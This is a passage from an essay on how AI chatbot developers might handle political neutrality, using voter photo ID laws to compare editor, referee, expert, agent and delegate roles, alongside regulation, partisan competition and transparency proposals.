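This works only if users know about the viewpoint before they rely on the answers, so the label has to appear in the product, not just in its terms of service. An editor also has to get the facts right. A conservative assistant may argue for photo ID, but it shouldn't invent cases of fraud.

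One problem is that labeling a model's political bias may not protect people from its influence. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when they knew about the bias. *AI's Political Architecture* adds that people treat AI as an adviser, not a broadcaster, and can't easily see what assumptions produced an answer. Defenders of the editor role can reply that newspapers also influence readers who know their politics, and few people think every newspaper should therefore be neutral.

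That is a good reply for a product that people seek out for its politics, but a weaker one for an assistant with a billion users or one that an employer has installed on everyone's computer. OpenAI and Anthropic also can't give that reply for their own chatbots, because both companies have told users to expect objectivity or even-handedness. Users can still hold them to a referee's standard, even though the companies can claim an editor's rights in court.

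### The referee

The referee applies the same rule whichever side benefits. Fisher and colleagues describe one version, *uniform neutrality*, as

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*)

Here *M* is the model, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are what the model knows about two different users. Both users should get nearly the same answer. A referee should also help equally well with an essay arguing for photo ID and one arguing against it.

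The philosophical case for this role comes from liberal neutrality. In one form John Rawls described, the state does nothing intended to favor one *comprehensive doctrine*, a person's whole view of what is right and good, over another. Under his related idea of *public reason*, people who exercise political power owe others reasons they could accept without sharing the same religion or philosophy. "No eligible citizen should lose their vote" and "voters should be able to trust the count" both meet this standard. "The law will help our party win" doesn't, so a referee wouldn't offer it as an argument for the law, although a full answer might mention it as a motive that critics suspect.

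Rawls was writing about states, which can force people to obey. A chatbot can't, and a dissatisfied user can stop using it, so a developer's duty of neutrality is weaker than a government's. Fisher and colleagues nevertheless apply the abstract principles to private developers. Their position becomes stronger as more people rely on a few chatbots for political information.

Researchers have turned part of the referee's job into a technical goal. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model *Overton-pluralistic* if

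*M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*)

where *W*(*x*) is the set of all reasonable answers to the question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a society considers acceptable. An earlier system achieved this by combining a base model with several models trained on different communities and another that summarized their output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to do it directly.

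Better training doesn't determine what belongs in *W*(*x*). For photo ID, the set might contain a strict requirement, a requirement with a sworn statement as an alternative, and no requirement. Someone has to decide whether to add abolishing voting by mail, which some supporters of ID laws also want. Rawls left "reasonable" vague, as Fisher and colleagues note, so his theory doesn't supply the list.

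This objection shows that a referee can't be perfectly neutral, but not that all referees are equally biased. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A list that people from both parties drew up in advance would be more neutral than one a company adjusts after each complaint. The referee should publish that list, apply the same rule even when the result embarrasses the company, and report which side was treated worse whenever the rule failed.

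### The expert

An expert's authority comes from knowing more than the user. The expert role is the easiest to defend on factual questions, because someone who asks whether voter ID laws reduce turnout wants the research, not a survey of opinions. The chatbot should describe how strong the evidence is, include findings inconvenient for either side, and revise its answer when better studies appear.

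The expert has no special authority on the "should" part of the user's question. Knowing the turnout research doesn't make anyone better at deciding how much inconvenience a state may impose on voters. An answer that moves from "impersonation is rare" to "so states should not require ID" has added a value judgment that readers may not notice.

A harder objection is that even a purely factual answer involves choices about what to include. A chatbot can make the law sound pointless by opening with how rare impersonation is, or harmless by opening with the turnout result. The developer can reduce this problem by asking people on each side which facts matter most to their case, then requiring the answer to include the accurate ones. The developer will still have to make some choices about order and emphasis, but critics can examine a written list of required facts much more easily than a model's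 habits.

### The agent

An agent serves the person using it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls a model *steerably pluralistic* if someone can faithfully steer it toward a particular perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of steerable pluralism, and contrasts such approaches with aligning every model to "Silicon Valley default" preferences. Fisher and colleagues use the term *reflective neutrality* for a system that mirrors each user's bias. The developer of such a system treats users alike by letting each have the slant they prefer.

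Respect for the user's judgment is a strong reason to write the letter against photo ID when someone asks for it. But if the model guesses that the user is a Democrat and leaves out the turnout study, that is accommodation, and the user may never find out what is missing. Voting rules also affect everyone, including people who have no say in what a chatbot tells someone else.

A lawyer argues for a client in public but tells the client the truth in private. A chatbot can similarly write a one-sided letter on request and separately tell the user that the legislature may raise the turnout research. It should follow the values users state without changing the facts, and let users see and delete what it has stored about them.

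The agent role can't determine the model's default answer, however, because an agent has no political instruction to follow when nobody has asked for a viewpoint. The developer still has to choose how the model answers the many people who just ask a political question.

### The delegate

As a delegate, the company carries out rules that the public has chosen. This role has the most democratic claim to legitimacy of the five, but how defensible it is depends largely on whether the public chooses the answers or the rules for answering.

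Choosing a model's answers by public opinion gives odd results. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 84 percent of Americans favored requiring photo ID to vote, so a delegate that follows the majority would answer "yes" to everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* describes *distributional pluralism*, in which the model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. That model would say "yes" to about 84 of every 100 users and "no" to the rest. Each user would see only one answer, drawn at random. If a million people asked, about 160,000 could post a real "no" as proof of left-wing bias, even though the answers as a whole represented the public accurately.

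Letting the public choose the rules is more promising. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The two models still showed similar political leanings on a test based on opinion surveys, so a public vote on the rules doesn't necessarily change a model's lean.

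*AI's Political Architecture* proposes another form of public input, using ordinary Americans' judgments of slant to guide a model's default. All three political groups in its survey preferred unslanted answers, so the public might favor a photo ID law and still want a chatbot that doesn't argue for it.

Fisher and colleagues warn that such methods can favor the majority. One remedy is to require support from more than one political group, for example by multiplying the groups' levels of approval. Suppose two parties of equal size vote on two possible rules. The first gets 95 percent of one party and 35 percent of the other, and the second gets 65 percent of both. Average support is 65 percent in each case, but the products differ:

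0.95 × 0.35 = 0.33

0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42

The second rule wins because neither party dislikes it as much. Polis, the online voting tool used in the 2023 experiment, can score proposals in a similar way.

The company still writes the questions, recruits the participants and decides what to do with the result. If it can ignore a vote it dislikes, it is only consulting the public. To act as a delegate, it would have to commit in advance to following the result, explain any departure from it and repeat the vote as opinion changes. The vote would also need limits, because it can't make a false claim about turnout true, and rules chosen by Americans would have little authority in Denmark.

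### Combining the roles

A developer can combine several roles. The most defensible default for a general-purpose chatbot is to act as an expert on facts and a referee on values, and to act as the user's agent when the user explicitly asks for one side. Public input is best suited to deciding the rules, particularly which questions count as contested. The editor's role belongs in products that advertise their politics.

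Under this combination, the AI would answer the photo ID question by reporting the rarity of impersonation and the turnout result, explaining the disagreement about burdens and security, and mentioning sworn statements and free IDs. It would not end with a recommendation. Someone at the Media Research Center could still object that the right answer is obviously yes, and a progressive could object that the response treats an unnecessary barrier as respectable, but the developer could show both of them the same rule.

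### Competition among partisan models

Some people would give up on a shared default and let openly partisan chatbots compete. There is a precedent in the press. In 1870, according to research cited in *AI’s Political Architecture*, almost 90 percent of urban American daily newspapers that covered politics advertised a connection to a party. Fisher and colleagues call the equivalent for AI *neutrality through diversity*, and define it as enough variation among the available models' answers:

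Var({*M*ᵢ(*x*)}) > *k*

The formula is too weak for its purpose. Three models at −0.4, 0 and +0.4 on the left-right line have a variance of about 0.107, but so do three models at −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1, which are all on the left. A diverse market also needs models on both sides of whichever reference point its critics use.

Such a market doesn't exist yet, because most major models lean left by default and even Arya often argues only for the left. New competitors also need money, computing power and users. *AI's Political Architecture* suggests the outcome could be healthy competition between informed viewpoints or a media system that billionaires control.

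Users could hardly accuse an openly conservative chatbot of hiding a conservative slant. But many people would choose the chatbot that agrees with them, as most participants did in the experiments with openly partisan bots. On photo ID laws, one side might hear only that impersonation is rare and the other only that turnout doesn't fall. Neither chatbot would have said anything false, but the two groups would argue about the same law from different facts.

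Competition works better as a check on a developer's default than as a replacement for it. The government has more freedom to promote competition than to regulate viewpoints. In *Moody*, the Court distinguished Texas's law from an older rule that made cable companies carry local broadcasters. The older rule was permissible because it was meant to keep the broadcasters in business, not to balance opinions.

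### The government as arbiter

The best argument for letting the government decide what counts as neutral is that voters can remove elected officials but not the head of an AI company. Texas made a similar case about social media. The main sponsor of its law complained that "West Coast oligarchs" were silencing conservatives, much as Vance complains about the makers of AI models. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

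As Justice Clarence Thomas objected, that passage was not needed to decide the case, and it concerned social media feeds. If courts extend it to chatbots, they would probably strike down a law requiring balanced answers, but the government could still set conditions for the models it buys.

There is also the practical objection that officials have a stake in what chatbots say about them and their policies. A legislature that has just passed a photo ID law is poorly placed to judge whether an answer about that law is fair. The digital rights group EFF warns that without First Amendment protection for chatbot outputs, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. Barthold adds that conservatives and liberals should both fear giving this power to a government their opponents control.

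From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Its defenders argued that because broadcast frequencies were scarce, the market could not guarantee access to every argument. Critics said that many stations avoided controversial subjects instead. An AI company that faced a penalty for each unbalanced answer would have a similar reason to make its chatbot refuse political questions.

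Companies and governments also disagree about which laws impose a viewpoint. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by automated systems in employment and other decisions. xAI said the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) describes how the Justice Department then filed its own complaint, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech. A court order paused enforcement and Colorado replaced the law, leaving the speech question open. The case is only a partial parallel because deciding whom to hire, unlike answering a question about photo ID, is an action with legal consequences.

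Governments can still do useful work without judging political answers. They can enforce laws against fraud and defamation, protect competition and, depending on how the courts rule, require some disclosure.

### What could earn acceptance

Psychologists who study courts and policing have found that people accept unfavorable decisions more readily when they consider the procedure fair. Whether this holds for chatbots is unknown, and the hostile media effect is a reason to expect a weaker effect. But a developer can at least let people who dislike an answer check how it was produced.

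A developer can start by publishing its rules and the reasons for them. For photo ID, it would state that it treats the policy as contested, list the facts an answer should include, and explain why. Fisher and colleagues propose a *political nutrition label* that would show a model's leanings on economic, social and other issues, and likely sources of bias such as the training data and the makeup of the development team. They suggest separate labels for different countries and languages. Information about staff could backfire, though, since DiGiuseppe and Robison made Sam Altman look like an ally of either party by choosing which true facts to present.

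Courts are now considering whether the government can require such disclosure. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and xAI has challenged it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a district judge found that the law likely doesn't violate the First Amendment, treating the summaries as commercial information that helps people choose a product. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports that result and argues that companies shouldn't decide what the public learns about their systems. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court on November 18 to reverse the decision, and that the court had published no ruling ten days later.

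Even if California wins, a law requiring companies to explain their political rules would be harder to defend than California's, because describing a dataset is more factual than describing what counts as balanced. The burden on companies would also matter. In the Florida case that led to *Moody*, an appeals court thought making platforms explain millions of decisions a day was too burdensome. Publishing one set of rules would be far easier than explaining every chatbot answer.

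Published rules don't show whether the model follows them, so outsiders need to test it. *AI's Political Architecture* argues that company self-grading "fails the legitimacy test" and reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. It proposes that third parties certify the testing methods and check companies' claims, without imposing one view of what is true. Independence is a matter of degree here too, since Andrew Hall, who wrote the essay, discloses paid advisory work for Meta on unrelated matters. A company could reduce suspicion by letting critics from the left and the right each choose an auditor, giving both auditors the same access, and publishing both reports in full.

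People also need a complaint system that separates factual errors from disagreements about values. If a conservative complains that the photo ID answer left out the turnout study, the company can check the answer against its list of required facts and correct it. If the complaint is that the chatbot didn't say "yes", the answer followed the rule, and the dispute is about whether photo ID belongs on the list of contested questions. Someone other than the team that wrote the list should hear that appeal, and the company should publish the decision and its reasons. Regular public summaries could show whether one side's complaints succeed more often, although a difference would not prove unfairness, because one side may have more valid complaints.

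User choice can settle some of the remaining disagreements. Someone tired of balanced answers could turn on a setting that makes the chatbot argue from a conservative, progressive or libertarian viewpoint, and the product could display that setting above every reply so that it appears in screenshots. The setting should change the arguments and emphasis but not the facts. A progressive could get a forceful case against photo ID requirements for voting, but the chatbot should not claim that research has shown a large drop in turnout.
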